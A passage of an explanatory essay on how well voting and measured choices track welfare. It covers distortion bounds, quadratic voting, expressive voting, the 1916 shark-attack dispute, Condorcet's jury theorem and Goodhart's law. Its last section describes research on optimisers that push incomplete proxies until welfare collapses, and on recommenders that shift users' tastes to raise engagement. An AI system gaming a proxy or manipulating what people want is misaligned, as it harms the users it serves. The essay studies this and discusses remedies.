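But a worst case may be a poor guide to ordinary elections. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) models voters whose rankings are partly random, though they usually rank an option higher if they value it more. In this model, plurality does much worse than the Borda count because several equally good options can split the vote and let a weak one win.

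A rule can also reduce the worst-case loss by choosing the winner by lottery, because utilities that make one possible winner a terrible choice may not make the others terrible. *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (2022) presents a lottery whose distortion is within a factor of four of the lowest possible. That lowest possible distortion is at least half the square root of the number of options. With 100 options, this lottery's distortion is at most 20, while the other rules' distortion can exceed 2,000 in the kind of election where they failed.

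### Voters as points on a map

In 2015 a group led by Elliot Anshelevich began to study a different limit on how much people can care. They treated voters and options as points in a space, where the distance between a voter and an option measures how bad it would be for that voter if the option won. The space could be a map of a town choosing where to build a clinic, or a political spectrum from left to right. In this model, distortion is the total distance from the voters to the winning option, divided by the smallest total distance for any available option.

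With two options, the voters' total distance from the majority's choice is at most three times their total distance from the better option. Suppose the winner W and the loser L are a distance *D* apart, and L would have been better for the *n* voters overall.

1. People who voted for W are at least as close to W as to L, so they lose nothing because W won. People who voted for L pay at most *D* extra, since they could travel to L and then on to W. At most half the voters chose L, so W costs at most *nD*/2 more than L.
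2. People who voted for W are at least *D*/2 from L. Otherwise they would be less than *D*/2 from both options, and the options would be less than *D* apart. At least half the voters chose W, so L costs at least *nD*/4.
3. The extra cost of W is therefore at most twice the cost of L, which makes the cost of W at most three times the cost of L.

A version of an example in *Randomized Social Choice Functions Under Metric Preferences* (Anshelevich and Postl, 2015) comes close to this limit. Suppose a town must build a clinic at one end of a mile-long road, at 0 or at 1. Of its 100 voters, 51 live at the midpoint and happen to vote for 0, and 49 live at 1. If the clinic is at 0, the voters travel 51 × 0.5 + 49 × 1 = 74.5 miles in total. If it were at 1, they would travel 25.5 miles. The ratio of the two totals is 2.92.

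The worst case is less bad when the majority is larger. If a share *s* of voters chose the winner, the same steps give a ratio of at most 2/*s* − 1, which is 2 for a two-thirds majority and 1.5 for an 80% majority. The limit is also lower when no voter is close to indifferent. By Anshelevich and Postl's inequalities, if everyone is at most half as far from their favourite as from the other option, the ratio can't exceed 2, however close the vote.

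A vote can stay within the limit of three and still leave people much worse off overall, as the town that voted for the lorries shows. We can put its two options 10 apart, with the 49 people on the street at the "no lorries" end and the other 51 at a distance of 4.5 from the option they voted for and 5.5 from the other. The total distance is then 719.5 with the lorries and 280.5 without them. The difference is 439, but the ratio is only 2.57 because the 51 are far from both options, which adds a large amount to both totals.

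Those unavoidable losses follow from treating people as points in space. In that model, a voter who barely cares which of two options wins, when the options are far apart, must be far from both. That is reasonable for a moderate choosing between two extremists, but not for someone who never goes near the street and wouldn't notice the lorries. When people like that decide a vote, the limit of three doesn't apply.

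Cai, Frank and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* that if a voting rule performs tolerably on every map that fits the ballots, it probably doesn't behave unreasonably. Their argument doesn't depend on believing in a particular map. It is a good reason to use the framework to compare voting rules, but not to treat three as a limit on the harm a real majority can do.

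### Many candidates

The proof for two options also covers any candidate who would beat each of the others one-on-one, since that candidate would beat the best one too. There may be no such candidate, because majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Copeland's rule, which elects whoever wins the most one-on-one contests, still guarantees a ratio of at most five. Under plurality, the worst-case ratio grows in proportion to the number of candidates.

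Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah (2020), in *Resolving the Optimal Metric Distortion Conjecture*, found a rule that guarantees a ratio of at most three for any number of candidates. No rule that always names a single winner can do better, because a tie between two candidates can produce a ratio of three. Their rule assigns each voter a partner, with no two voters sharing one, and elects a candidate whom every voter likes at least as much as their partner's first choice. Gkatzelis and colleagues prove that some candidate always allows such a pairing.

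To see why this guarantees a factor of three, suppose that Joe's partner is Mary, the rule elects W, and the best candidate is B. Joe is at least as close to W as to Mary's first choice. His distance to her first choice is at most the length of a route from him to B, then to Mary, then to her first choice. The last stage is no longer than the distance from Mary to B, because she likes her first choice at least as much as B. Joe's distance to W is therefore at most his own distance to B plus twice Mary's. When we add this up over all voters, each person's distance to B counts once as their own and twice as somebody's partner, so the total distance to W is at most three times the total distance to B.

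Lotteries reduce the average travel distance further. If 50 of the town's voters lived at the midpoint of the road and 50 at the far end, they would travel a total of 75 miles to the wrong clinic and 25 to the right one. Tossing a coin would give an average total of 50 miles, twice the minimum. Letting one randomly chosen voter decide guarantees only that the average total in a large election will be at most slightly less than three times the minimum.

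Charikar, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Breaking the Metric Voting Distortion Barrier*, were the first to get clearly below three, at 2.753. They combined two lotteries that do badly in different kinds of election. One comes from a game in which two players each name a candidate and a randomly chosen voter picks the winner. If the voters are Ann, Ben and Cara, each player's best strategy is to name the park, the library and the car park a third of the time each, so the lottery gives each a one-in-three chance.

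In September 2026, Cai and colleagues achieved a distortion of 2.1248 with a lottery from a related game. They credit the main ideas of their analysis to two of OpenAI's models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Two months later, *Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates* (Seddighin and Seddighin, 2026) showed that a lottery between just two well-chosen candidates can always achieve a distortion below 3.

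| Kind of rule | Best ratio guaranteed so far | No such rule can guarantee less than |
|---|---|---|
| Always names a single winner | 3 | 3 |
| Lottery between two candidates | Barely under 3 | 2.33 |
| Lottery among any number of candidates | 2.1248 | 2.1126 |

Seddighin and Seddighin wanted a shorter list because lotteries among many candidates are hard to explain and audit, and may include people most voters find unacceptable. The improvement they prove for all elections is far too small to matter in practice, but they can guarantee 2.33 if half the voters share a first choice. That guarantee is still an average, which does little for the people who lose, since the draw happens only once.

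### Buying votes at a squared price

A government could give people a reason to reveal how much they care, instead of guessing it from rankings. In quadratic voting, which the economist Glen Weyl developed with Steven Lalley and Eric Posner, people buy votes for the side they favour and pay the square of the number they buy. The organisers then share out the money among everyone.

| Votes bought | Total price | Price of the last vote |
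|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 9 | 5 |
| 4 | 16 | 7 |

Each extra vote costs more than the one before, so a voter stops buying when the next vote would cost more than it is worth to her. Suppose she can buy fractions of a vote. Once she has *v* votes, the marginal price is 2*v* per vote. If her stake in the result is *u* and each vote has a chance *p* of changing it, a vote is worth *pu* to her. She therefore buys votes until 2*v* = *pu*, which gives her *v* = *pu*/2 votes. Someone with ten times the stake buys ten times as many votes if *p* is the same for both.

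Other pricing rules don't have this property. If every vote cost the same, people who valued a vote at more than the price would buy as many as they could afford, and everyone else would buy none. If the total price were the cube of the number of votes, someone with ten times the stake would buy only about three times as many.

Suppose everyone in the town with the lorries thinks each vote has a 20% chance of changing the result. Each of the 51 people who would gain 1 buys a tenth of a vote for 0.01, and each of the 49 who would lose 10 buys one vote for 1. The lorries then lose by 49 votes to 5.1, and the town avoids the loss of 439. In a real election the chance would be far smaller and people would buy far fewer votes, but the ten-to-one ratio would remain. Lalley and Weyl proved that if people's stakes are independent draws from the same distribution, the share of possible welfare that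 quadratic voting wastes shrinks towards zero as the electorate grows.

People may misjudge their chance of changing the result, though, and if one side overestimates it more than the other, that side will buy too many votes. Charging money also favours the rich. If two voters care equally about the result but a dollar matters a tenth as much to one of them, that voter buys ten times as many votes. So most trials have given everyone the same number of credits to spend across several questions. With 100 credits, someone could buy ten votes on one question, or six on one and eight on another.

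In 2019 Democrats in Colorado's House of Representatives used credits to set priorities among more than 100 bills competing for money, and an equal pay bill came first. The trial showed that legislators could use the system, but not that it led them to a better decision. Alessandra Casella and Luis Sanchez tested quadratic voting with Californians, using four proposals for the state's 2016 ballot. The minority sometimes won, and they estimated that average welfare was higher than under majority rule. Storable votes, a simpler scheme that lets people put extra votes towards the proposals they care about most, worked about as well. David Quarfoot and colleagues randomly assigned people to answer a policy survey with either credits or an ordinary rating scale, and found some evidence that credits gave a clearer picture of what the most strongly motivated people wanted.

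Credits measure how much a person cares about one question compared with the others on the ballot, not compared with other people. A woman who would lose her home under one proposal and a man who finds it mildly annoying will both put all their credits on it if neither cares about the other questions. If the town gave people credits for the lorry question alone, everyone would spend them all, since they would have no other use for them. Each person would then cast the same number of votes, and the lorries would win as before.

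Groups can cheat by coordinating. One person pays 100 for ten votes, but ten friends who buy one each pay 10 in total. If the 51 people who want the lorries all secretly agreed to buy 0.97 votes each, they would have 49.47 votes and beat the 49 on the other side. Each would pay 0.94 to gain 1, so the deal would be worthwhile even before they got any money back. A secret ballot makes such a deal hard to enforce, because each of the 51 would be tempted to let the others pay, but it doesn't stop one person from voting under ten names to pay less.

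## Do people vote for what would benefit them?

The town that voted for the lorries made a bad decision even though all its residents knew what was good for them and voted for it. Real voters often know little about the options, and some are not trying to benefit themselves. No method of counting ballots can recover what would benefit people if the ballots don't record it.

### Why a vote is not like a purchase

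Someone who buys a car gets the car she picks, so if she spends a weekend comparing models and finds a better one, she gets the whole benefit. A voter gets whatever most people pick, so her choice affects her only if it decides the outcome. Suppose a policy is worth $10,000 to her and her vote has a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding whether it passes. Her expected gain from voting for it is a tenth of a cent, so a weekend spent studying the policy is worth almost nothing to her. The economist Anthony Downs made this argument in 1957, and economists call the result rational ignorance.

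The odds in the example are realistic. *Experimental Evidence on Expressive Voting* (Tyran and Wagner, 2016) cites an estimate that one vote in the 2008 US presidential election had, on average, a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding it.

A voter who cares about other people has good reason to study the candidates, while a selfish voter has almost none. If the better candidate would be worth $100 to each of 330 million Americans, a 1 in 60 million chance of electing that candidate is worth $550 in total. Derek Parfit defended voting with a similar argument in 1984.

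Even selfish people may enjoy voting. Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan compared voters to sports fans, who cheer to show loyalty rather than to affect the score. In 1993 Brennan and Loren Lomasky developed this into a theory of expressive voting. If voting for her usual party gives the woman in the example one cent's worth of satisfaction, that outweighs the tenth of a cent, and she may vote against a policy worth $10,000 to her. Bryan Caplan extended the argument to beliefs in 2007. Unlike a shopper who is wrong about a car, a voter who is wrong about foreign trade loses almost nothing by her mistake, so she can believe whatever she finds most agreeable.

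Gordon Tullock described an extreme case in 1971. A man refuses to give $100 to charity but votes for a tax that would take $100 from everyone and give it to the same charity. Suppose 1,001 people each get $1 worth of satisfaction from voting yes and think they have a 1 in 200 chance of deciding the result. A yes vote has an expected cost of 50 cents, which is less than the satisfaction is worth, so they all vote yes. The tax passes and each person ends up $99 worse off.

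But the man might sincerely want the tax. His donation would raise $100, while the tax would raise $100,100, and he may think only the larger sum is worth his $100. His two choices conflict only if he would vote against the tax knowing that his vote would decide the matter.

### Votes that barely count

If expressive voting works as Brennan and Lomasky describe, people should vote more generously when their votes are less likely to matter. Tyran (2002) tested this in *Voting when Money and Morals Conflict*, using a proposal like Tullock's. In the version published in 2004, 220 people each received about $10 and voted on whether to give everyone's money to charity. Tyran also asked them how they expected others to vote. People who felt certain of the result should have been the most willing to vote yes, whichever result they expected. Instead, people were more likely to vote yes the more yes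 votes they expected from others. They may have wanted to be on the winning side, or they may have assumed that other people thought as they did.

Shayo and Harel (2012), in *Non-consequentialist voting*, varied the chance that a person's vote would decide the result. They put 360 people into groups of six, in which four members had money at stake and two did not. Each member voted on how to divide $50 among the four, and a computer drew one ballot to decide. When members with money at stake had a 24% chance of having their ballot drawn, 29% of them voted for an equal split. When the chance was 0.01%, 40% did, which was still a minority. To tell generosity from carelessness, the researchers also offered an option that made others worse off without benefiting the voter. They concluded that at least 12.5% of people cared about how they voted apart from any effect on the result.

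Feddersen, Gailmard and Sandroni found clearer support in *Moral Bias in Large Elections* (2009), an experiment with 104 people, but Emir Kamenica and Louisa Egan Brad found no effect among 459 people. Of the nine experiments that Tyran and Wagner count, two clearly support the theory, three support it weakly and four don't support it.

These experiments may not tell us much about national elections, because even a 0.01% chance of being decisive is a thousand times higher than one in ten million. Voters may also misjudge their chances. Many participants in *Beliefs and voting decisions* (2008) still greatly overestimated how likely they were to be decisive after repeated votes. People who overestimate this have more reason to vote for what they want.

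Real elections also provide some evidence. In French presidential elections, some overseas territories used to vote after exit polls from the mainland had made the result clear. According to a study that Tyran and Wagner describe, this reduced turnout there by only about 11%. The people who still voted can hardly have expected to change the result. They may have chosen the candidate they really wanted, and many may have turned out from a sense of duty.

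In November 2018, the Swiss voted on whether to subsidise farmers who let their cows keep their horns. Supporters said this would spare animals pain, while opponents said farmers might tie up horned cows. Before the vote, Mechtenberg, Perino and colleagues (2024), in *Self-signaling in voting*, told randomly chosen voters about research suggesting that good-hearted people tend to be good to animals. The message had no bearing on whether the subsidy would help cows, but it raised the share who later reported voting yes by 6.8 percentage points. People who got it read much the same arguments as everyone else but found those in favour more convincing. The votes were self-reported, and some people may have guessed what the researchers hoped to hear. Still, the result suggests that people sometimes vote for a policy because supporting it makes them feel like good people.

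### Voting for oneself or for the country

A careful voter may choose the party she thinks would be best for the country rather than the one she thinks would be best for her. Reading her vote as a statement of what she wants for herself would then be a mistake.

The result is even harder to interpret when some people vote for their own interests and others vote for the public good, as the philosopher Jonathan Wolff pointed out in 1994. Suppose a proposal would benefit 40 of a town's 100 residents, who all vote for it out of self-interest. The other 60 vote for what they think is best for the town, and 12 of them support the proposal. It passes by 52 votes to 48. Yet it benefits only a minority, and if the 40 who gain hold the same range of opinions as the other 60, only about 20 of the 100 residents think it is good for the town.

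In the United States, people's views of the national economy predict their votes better than their own finances do, according to the research that Prosser, Larner and Fernández-Roldán Díaz review in *Self-interest, Sociotropy and Social Policy*. That doesn't prove that voters are public-spirited. Donald Kinder and Roderick Kiewiet warned in 1981 that a selfish voter may see the national economy as better evidence than her own pay of what the government can do for her, since her pay depends on many things besides politics.

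Studies of particular policies give a clearer test, because researchers can work out who stands to gain. *Self-Interest vs. Symbolic Politics in Policy Attitudes and Presidential Voting* (Sears, Lau and colleagues, 1980) looked at unemployment, health insurance, crime, and the busing of children to desegregate schools. Self-interest had very little effect on people's opinions or votes on these issues, far less than long-standing attitudes such as liberalism or conservatism.

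Newman and Roman (2025), in *Self-interest and voter support for defund the police*, studied a Los Angeles County ballot measure that threatened the budget of the county sheriff's department. Everyone in the county could vote on it, but only some of them relied on the sheriff for policing. The researchers compared neighbouring precincts on either side of the department's boundary. If people voted to protect their own police service, support should have been lower in the precincts the sheriff policed. Newman and Roman found little or no sign of this, and concluded that attitudes towards minorities largely drove the vote.

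Other researchers have found evidence of self-interest by making the stakes explicit. Prosser and colleagues asked people in a survey of 3,041 about a 10% rise in the state pension for households below an income limit, set at random at £14,999, £29,999 or £49,999. A household on £20,000 would qualify only under the two higher limits. People who would qualify liked the proposal more, particularly when the limit was low. Haselswerdt (2020), in *Carving Out*, used proposals that spare people above or below a certain age, to separate self-interest from sympathy with similar people. He too found that self-interest affected opinions, including those of older Americans whom a proposal exempted from cuts to Medicare, their public health insurance.

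One explanation for the conflicting results is that people vote in their own interests when they can see what they are. A pension rise with a stated income limit is easy to understand, but few people know what a budget cut would do to policing on their street.

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as self-interest. In *Self-Interest Is Often a Major Determinant of Issue Attitudes*, Weeden and Kurzban (2017) include much more than money, such as religious minorities' opposition to religious discrimination. A critic at Econlib (2015) objected that researchers often don't know which policy is in someone's interest. To know whether a higher income tax would benefit someone, we would have to know its effect on how much people work and how many people employers hire, which economists find very hard to measure.

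Elections for office add another difficulty because a vote for a candidate covers hundreds of policies at once. The Belfer Center's *Do voters pursue their economic self interest* notes that someone may know a candidate will cut her health benefits and vote for him anyway because she believes in small government. Her vote may therefore be poor evidence of what would make her better off, even if it accurately reflects what she thinks is right.

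### Sharks and the president

Many people judge a government by how life has gone since the last election, which political scientists call retrospective voting. It takes little knowledge, and it makes a ballot something like a report on the voter's recent welfare. But if voters also punish governments for bad luck, they may vote out a good government.

The best-known example comes from *Democracy for Realists* by Achen and Bartels, who defend it in *Statistics as If Politics Mattered* (2018). In the summer of 1916, sharks killed four people in New Jersey. Holidaymakers stayed away, and resorts reported that about three-quarters of their rooms were empty at the height of the season. That November, President Woodrow Wilson's share of the vote in the state's four beach counties was about 3 percentage points lower than Achen and Bartels would have expected from his 1912 result and the strength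 of local party organisations. They concluded that voters had blamed him for the sharks.

In *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?*, Fowler and Hall (2016) first looked at all 97 fatal shark attacks in the United States between 1872 and 2012. On average, an attack lowered the governing party's vote share in the county where it happened by half a percentage point, which they could not distinguish from zero. They then reanalyzed the New Jersey case, varying the choices Achen and Bartels had made.

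| Comparison | Estimated effect on Wilson's share |
|---|---|
| Four beach counties with the rest of the state (the original) | −3.2 points |
| Only the two counties where attacks happened | −2.8 |
| All the state's coastal counties | −2.1 |
| Beach towns with nearby towns in Ocean County (the original) | −12.8 |
| The same towns plus Seaside Park | −5.6 |
| Beach towns with nearby towns in all four beach counties | +0.4 |

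Only the two original estimates are statistically significant. Fowler and Hall also looked at 593 state elections with no recent shark attacks. In 32% of them, the vote in coastal counties differed from the vote inland by at least as much as the 3 points in New Jersey in 1916, so that gap is weak evidence that shark attacks affected the vote.

Achen and Bartels reply that they never claimed sharks usually affect elections. They argue that the 1916 attacks mattered because the attacks ruined a season's business and people explicitly blamed the president. They think several of the alternative comparisons make no historical sense, including one that treats Hudson County, with its docks and warehouses, as a beach resort. When they tried other ways of allowing for immigrant voters and city politics, the estimated loss stayed at around 3 points.

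Achen and Bartels also defend leaving out Seaside Park, a town with 90 voters in 1916. Fowler and Hall had included it because its boundaries hadn't changed since 1912, but Achen and Bartels argue that its electorate had changed. People in the settlement next door officially belonged to a township whose only polling place was on the mainland, more than 11 miles away by two trains, so in 1912 they almost certainly voted in Seaside Park. The settlement became a separate borough in 1913, and in that year's election Seaside Park's total vote fell and the Democratic share jumped by 10 points, as one would expect if a group of mostly Republican voters had left.

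This part of the reply is convincing, but it restores the result only for Ocean County. Achen and Bartels decline to assess the towns in the other three counties because they think Fowler and Hall give too little detail about them. Their answer to the comparison with other elections is weaker. They say coastal and inland voters often differ for ordinary political reasons, and that this doesn't prove sharks had no effect in 1916. That is true, but if such gaps are common, something other than sharks could easily have caused this one.

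*Beaches or Boarding?* (2026) re-examines the 1916 shark attacks and notes that recent studies disagree about whether voters punish politicians for irrelevant events. Fowler and Montagne, in *Irrelevant Events like College Football Games Do Not Likely Influence Elections*, dispute another famous example. The evidence from the shark attacks is too uncertain to support a general conclusion about voters. Achen and Bartels have broader evidence from droughts and floods throughout the twentieth century, which Fowler and Hall don't address. Even so, a voter who punishes a government after a drought may be reasonable if the drought revealed how badly the government handles emergencies.

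### Voting for a second choice

People who know exactly what they want may still have good reason not to vote for it. Suppose 45 voters prefer the right-wing candidate, 30 prefer the centrist, and 25 prefer the left-wing candidate but would rather have the centrist than the right-winger. If everyone votes for their favourite, the right-winger wins. If the 25 switch to the centrist, he wins with 55 votes, and the results show no support for the left-wing candidate even though 25 voters liked that candidate best.

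Asking people to rank all the options doesn't solve the problem. In the earlier Borda count, the library beat the park by 7 points to 6, although three of the five voters ranked the park first and the library second. If those three pretend to like the library least, the park still gets 6 points, but the library falls to 4 and the car park gets 5. The park wins, and three of the five ballots rank the library last although nobody thinks it is the worst option.

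Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s that under nearly every voting rule, a voter can sometimes get a better result by misreporting their ranking of the options. This is true of any rule that accepts all possible rankings, always picks a single winner without using chance, and allows at least three options to win, unless one voter dictates the result. With only two options, majority rule avoids the problem, because voting for the option one likes less can never help.

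The theorem doesn't show how often such situations arise. In a large election, a single voter gains as little from a tactical vote as from a well-informed one, so someone who votes only to express her views would vote for her favourite. Many people do vote tactically, though, which suggests that they care about the result even when they are very unlikely to decide it.

### Can mistakes cancel out?

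A large group can choose well even if most of its members know little. Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, is about people voting on a question with one right answer. If each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and their mistakes are independent, a larger group is more likely to reach the right answer.

| Chance that each voter is right | 3 voters | 101 voters | 1,001 voters | 10,001 voters |
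|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 57% | 84% | 99.9% | Almost 100% |
| 51% | 51% | 58% | 74% | 98% |
| 49% | 49% | 42% | 26% | 2% |

An average 55% chance of choosing correctly could mean that every voter knows a little, or that one in ten knows the answer and the rest guess at random. In the second case, the guesses split almost evenly, so the informed minority decides the vote.

The theorem can apply to interests as well as facts. Suppose 60% of voters would benefit from option A and 40% from option B, and each has a 55% chance of correctly identifying which is better for them. About 51% will vote for A (33% correctly and 18% by mistake), so in a large electorate the option that benefits the majority will nearly always win. But this assumes both groups are equally well informed. If the majority only guess while the minority are right 60% of the time, A gets about 46% and loses.

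Independence is the hardest condition to meet. If 10,001 people all vote as one of three equally popular newspapers advises, and each newspaper has a 55% chance of being right, the majority is right only 57% of the time, the same as with three independent voters. Shared mistakes can be even worse. Caplan argues that the public tends to underestimate the benefits of trade and markets, and when most people lean the wrong way, the bottom row of the table applies. He identifies mistakes largely by comparing the public's views with those of economists, who may have biases of their own.

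Voters can also use cues instead of studying the issues. The political scientist Arthur Lupia studied California's 1988 vote on several competing car insurance plans. He found that people who knew little except which plan the insurance industry supported voted much like well-informed people. A cue works well if the voter knows the interests of whoever is giving it. But if millions of people follow the same cue, their mistakes are no longer independent.

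Perhaps the best defence of elections is that they can protect people's welfare even if votes measure it badly. Voters may not know which economic policy would serve them best, but they usually know when they are hungry or at war, and they can remove the government peacefully. Governments that expect this have reason to prevent disasters. Sen has argued that this is why famines don't happen in functioning democracies with a free press.

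### Paying people to predict the result

Camara, Immorlica and Lucier (2025), in *Eliciting Informed Preferences*, propose a way to make learning worthwhile. A randomly chosen group, such as a citizens' assembly, chooses between two options by majority vote. Before voting, each member predicts the margin of victory. The organisers pay members for accurate predictions, but not for how they vote.

Suppose an assembly is considering a new tram line, and many members vaguely fear that it will be noisy. A member who cares only about the result has little reason to read a study of the noise, because her vote probably won't decide the result. But if other members are reading the study too, it will help her predict their votes, and the organisers will pay her for that. Members have reason to keep learning as long as there is more to learn that would affect many people's votes. The mistakes that remain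 after that are peculiar to each person, so they tend to cancel out. The bets thus help create the independence that Condorcet had to assume.

The scheme rewards members for learning about each other, not directly for learning what would benefit themselves. It can fail if nobody else reads the study, because a member who does may learn nothing about how the others will vote. Camara and colleagues show that with suitable rewards, a mechanism of this general kind picks a nearly ideal option when things go well, and otherwise does no worse than choosing whichever option looked better at the start.

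They derive the simple version, with a majority vote and bets, only under strong assumptions and with no limit on the organisers' spending. The payments may be affordable for an assembly of 500 people. Paying 150 million voters $50 each would cost a government $7.5 billion per election, and $50 might not persuade many of them to read about trams.

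## What happens when a system is built to maximise the choices it measures?

A shopkeeper who counts her sales learns something about what her customers want. If she then tries to raise sales by any means, she learns less from the count, because a rise could come from baking better bread or from putting sweets where children can reach them. Software can optimise for a target like this far more thoroughly than she could, and it can also raise the count by changing what people want.

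### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, remarked that statistical patterns tend to break down once policymakers use them for control. People now apply this observation, known as Goodhart's law, to all kinds of targets, usually in the wording that *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) gives: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

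This can happen even if nobody reacts to the target. Suppose a company has 10,000 posts to choose from. For 9,990 of them, the number of clicks per thousand views equals the post's value to readers, and these values are spread evenly from 0 to 50. The other ten are clickbait, which is worth nothing to readers but gets 100 clicks per thousand views.

| Posts the company shows, by number of clicks | Average value to readers |
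|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 25 |
| Top 5,000 | 37 |
| Top 1,000 | 47 |
| Top 100 | 45 |
| Top 20 | 25 |
| Top 10 | 0 |

The company benefits from being more selective until it shows only about the top 450 posts. If it narrows the selection further, clickbait makes up more and more of what it shows. In practice, writers would also notice that clickbait does well and produce more of it.

Whether a target fails this badly depends on how wrong the measure can be. *Take Goodhart Seriously* finds that if extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme values of the real goal, further optimisation becomes useless or harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) also defines a case in which the proxy stays informative however strongly anyone optimises it, and the goal rises to its maximum. So a company that maximises clicks won't necessarily harm its users, but a past correlation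 between clicks and value doesn't show that they are safe.

### When the proxy leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a stronger result about incomplete proxies. In its model, a person cares about several features of the world and wants more of each. A machine receives a target that covers only some of these features, and it keeps changing the world until the target is as high as possible. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the machine can increase one feature only by reducing another.

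For example, suppose a town's online feed provides amusement and affects goodwill between neighbours, and the residents' welfare is the sum of the two. Gentle jokes reduce goodwill only slightly, but once those run out, the remaining jokes mock somebody. With *a* units of amusement, the most goodwill the town can have is 10 − *a*²/20, where negative values mean hostility.

| Amusement | Goodwill | Welfare |
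|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 5 | 15 |
| 20 | −10 | 10 |
| 30 | −35 | −5 |
| 40 | −70 | −30 |

If the software maximises amusement alone, the residents' welfare rises until amusement reaches 10, then falls as amusement increases further.

According to the theorem, this will happen with any incomplete target, whichever features it covers and however the machine searches, if two conditions hold. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to something either impossible or bad. In the town, each extra unit of amusement reduces goodwill by more than the last, so further amusement eventually does more harm than good. Second, something that the target omits must be able to fall far enough. If both conditions hold, the machine will eventually push the person's welfare below any level we name, however low. If goodwill in the town could never fall below −10, the software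 would have to stop at 20 units of amusement, and the residents would be no worse off than without the feed.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a recommender system whose designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. A target can include only two of these. Whichever two the designer picks, total welfare eventually falls below where it started.

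Real companies usually stop well short of the limit. Users have limited time, and those who get too little from a feed can leave, as the forward-looking self does in the two-selves model. X's ranking apparently did not maximise even the time people spent on X. The theorem is therefore a better guide to the effects of stronger optimisation than to the amount of harm any present feed does.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. One is to prevent the machine from changing anything the target omits, which is hard to do when nobody has a full list of what people care about. The other is to keep revising the target so that it always includes the features that would currently benefit the person most for the resources used. They prove that welfare can then keep rising, provided that the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for the person to react. X's frequent changes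 to its weights are a rough version of the second remedy, except that X, rather than its users, decides when to intervene.

### Changing what people want

The theorem assumes that people's wants stay the same while the system operates. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith doubted that this was true even of ordinary markets. In *The Affluent Society* (1958), he argued that producers in rich countries increasingly create the wants they satisfy, partly through advertising. He imagined a man whom demons seize every morning with a passion for silk shirts or kitchenware. We would applaud anyone who made him a shirt if the demons came on their own, but the applause seems misplaced if making shirts is what stirs them up.

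Friedrich Hayek replied in 1961 that people learn their wants from others, apart from a few basic ones such as food and shelter. Nobody would want novels if nobody had ever written one, but that doesn't make the desire to read them unimportant. He added that each producer is only one of many influences on people, so no single producer can determine what they want.

Hayek was right that a want can be worth satisfying wherever it came from, but Galbraith's argument is still a problem for anyone who measures welfare by consumer surplus. Suppose an advertisement raises what a woman would pay for a coat from 60 to 100, and the coat costs 50. Her measured surplus rises from 10 to 50. Perhaps she learned that the coat is warmer than she had thought, and 50 is the right figure. Or perhaps the advertisement made her ashamed of the coat she already had, and buying the new one only makes her feel as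 she did before she saw the advertisement. An economist looking only at prices and purchases would record the same gain in both cases.

Recommender systems can influence tastes more directly, because they choose what each person sees next. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz, 2023) lists fixed tastes among the unrealistic assumptions of a simple model of these systems. Suppose a woman gets 6 units of enjoyment from each cookery post and 4 from her first political post, but each political post she reads increases her enjoyment of the next one by 1 unit, up to a limit of 9. A system that looks only one post ahead will show her cookery, and ten posts will give her 60 units. A system that plans ten posts ahead will show her politics, because ten political posts will give her 75 units (4 + 5 + 6 + 7 + 8, then five 9s).

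Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to detect and discourage changes that recommenders cause in users' tastes. They trained a model of how tastes change on records of what simulated users had seen and chosen. A company could use such a model to predict how a new recommender would change its users' tastes before releasing it. They then judged each recommender's choices by three sets of tastes: those the users had at the time, those they had started with, and those they would have developed if the recommendations had been random. Finally, they trained a recommender to do well by all three.

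| Tastes used as the standard | Recommender that looks one step ahead | Recommender that plans ahead | Planner trained on all three standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Their initial tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Their tastes after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The ordinary planner scores best by the first standard, which is closest to what companies measure, and worst by the other two. Training on all three standards reduced engagement, as measured by the first, by about 30%.

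These results come from simulated users. Carroll and colleagues designed them so that a recommender could increase engagement by changing their tastes, and noted that nobody had yet measured how much real systems do this. Random recommendations are also an odd stand-in for how a person's tastes would develop naturally. We have evidence that a real feed can change people, since seven weeks of X's ranking moved some users' political opinions to the right in an experiment. But the experiment doesn't show whether that change made those users more engaged.

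In 1942, Joseph Schumpeter made an argument about politics similar to Galbraith's. He thought politicians largely manufacture the will of the people, much as advertisers manufacture demand. Evidence from campaigns suggests they have less influence than that. When Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments in 2018, their best estimate was that advertisements and contact from campaigners had no effect on which candidate Americans chose in general elections. Campaigns had more effect in primaries and votes on ballot measures, where people can't rely on party to decide. Television advertising in the 2006 race for governor of Texas did move voters, but most of the effect disappeared within about a week.

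Politicians may have more influence over what their supporters think about policy. The political scientist Gabriel Lenz found that many people first choose a politician and then adopt that politician's views. If so, a president who cites his voters' support for a policy may be citing an opinion they adopted from him.

### By whose tastes?

Ten cookery posts would have been worth 60 to the woman by either her original tastes or her new ones. The ten political posts were worth 40 by her original tastes and 90 by her new ones, so the feed left her either 20 worse off or 30 better off, depending on which tastes are used.

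If we judge only by people's earlier tastes, we have to say that a piano teacher harms a child who would rather have been playing football, even if the child grows up to love music. Judging only by later tastes would justify any manipulation that works well enough. Carroll and colleagues hedge by adding up the scores from all three standards, and they concede that a system that tried to keep people's tastes unchanged would also be undesirable.

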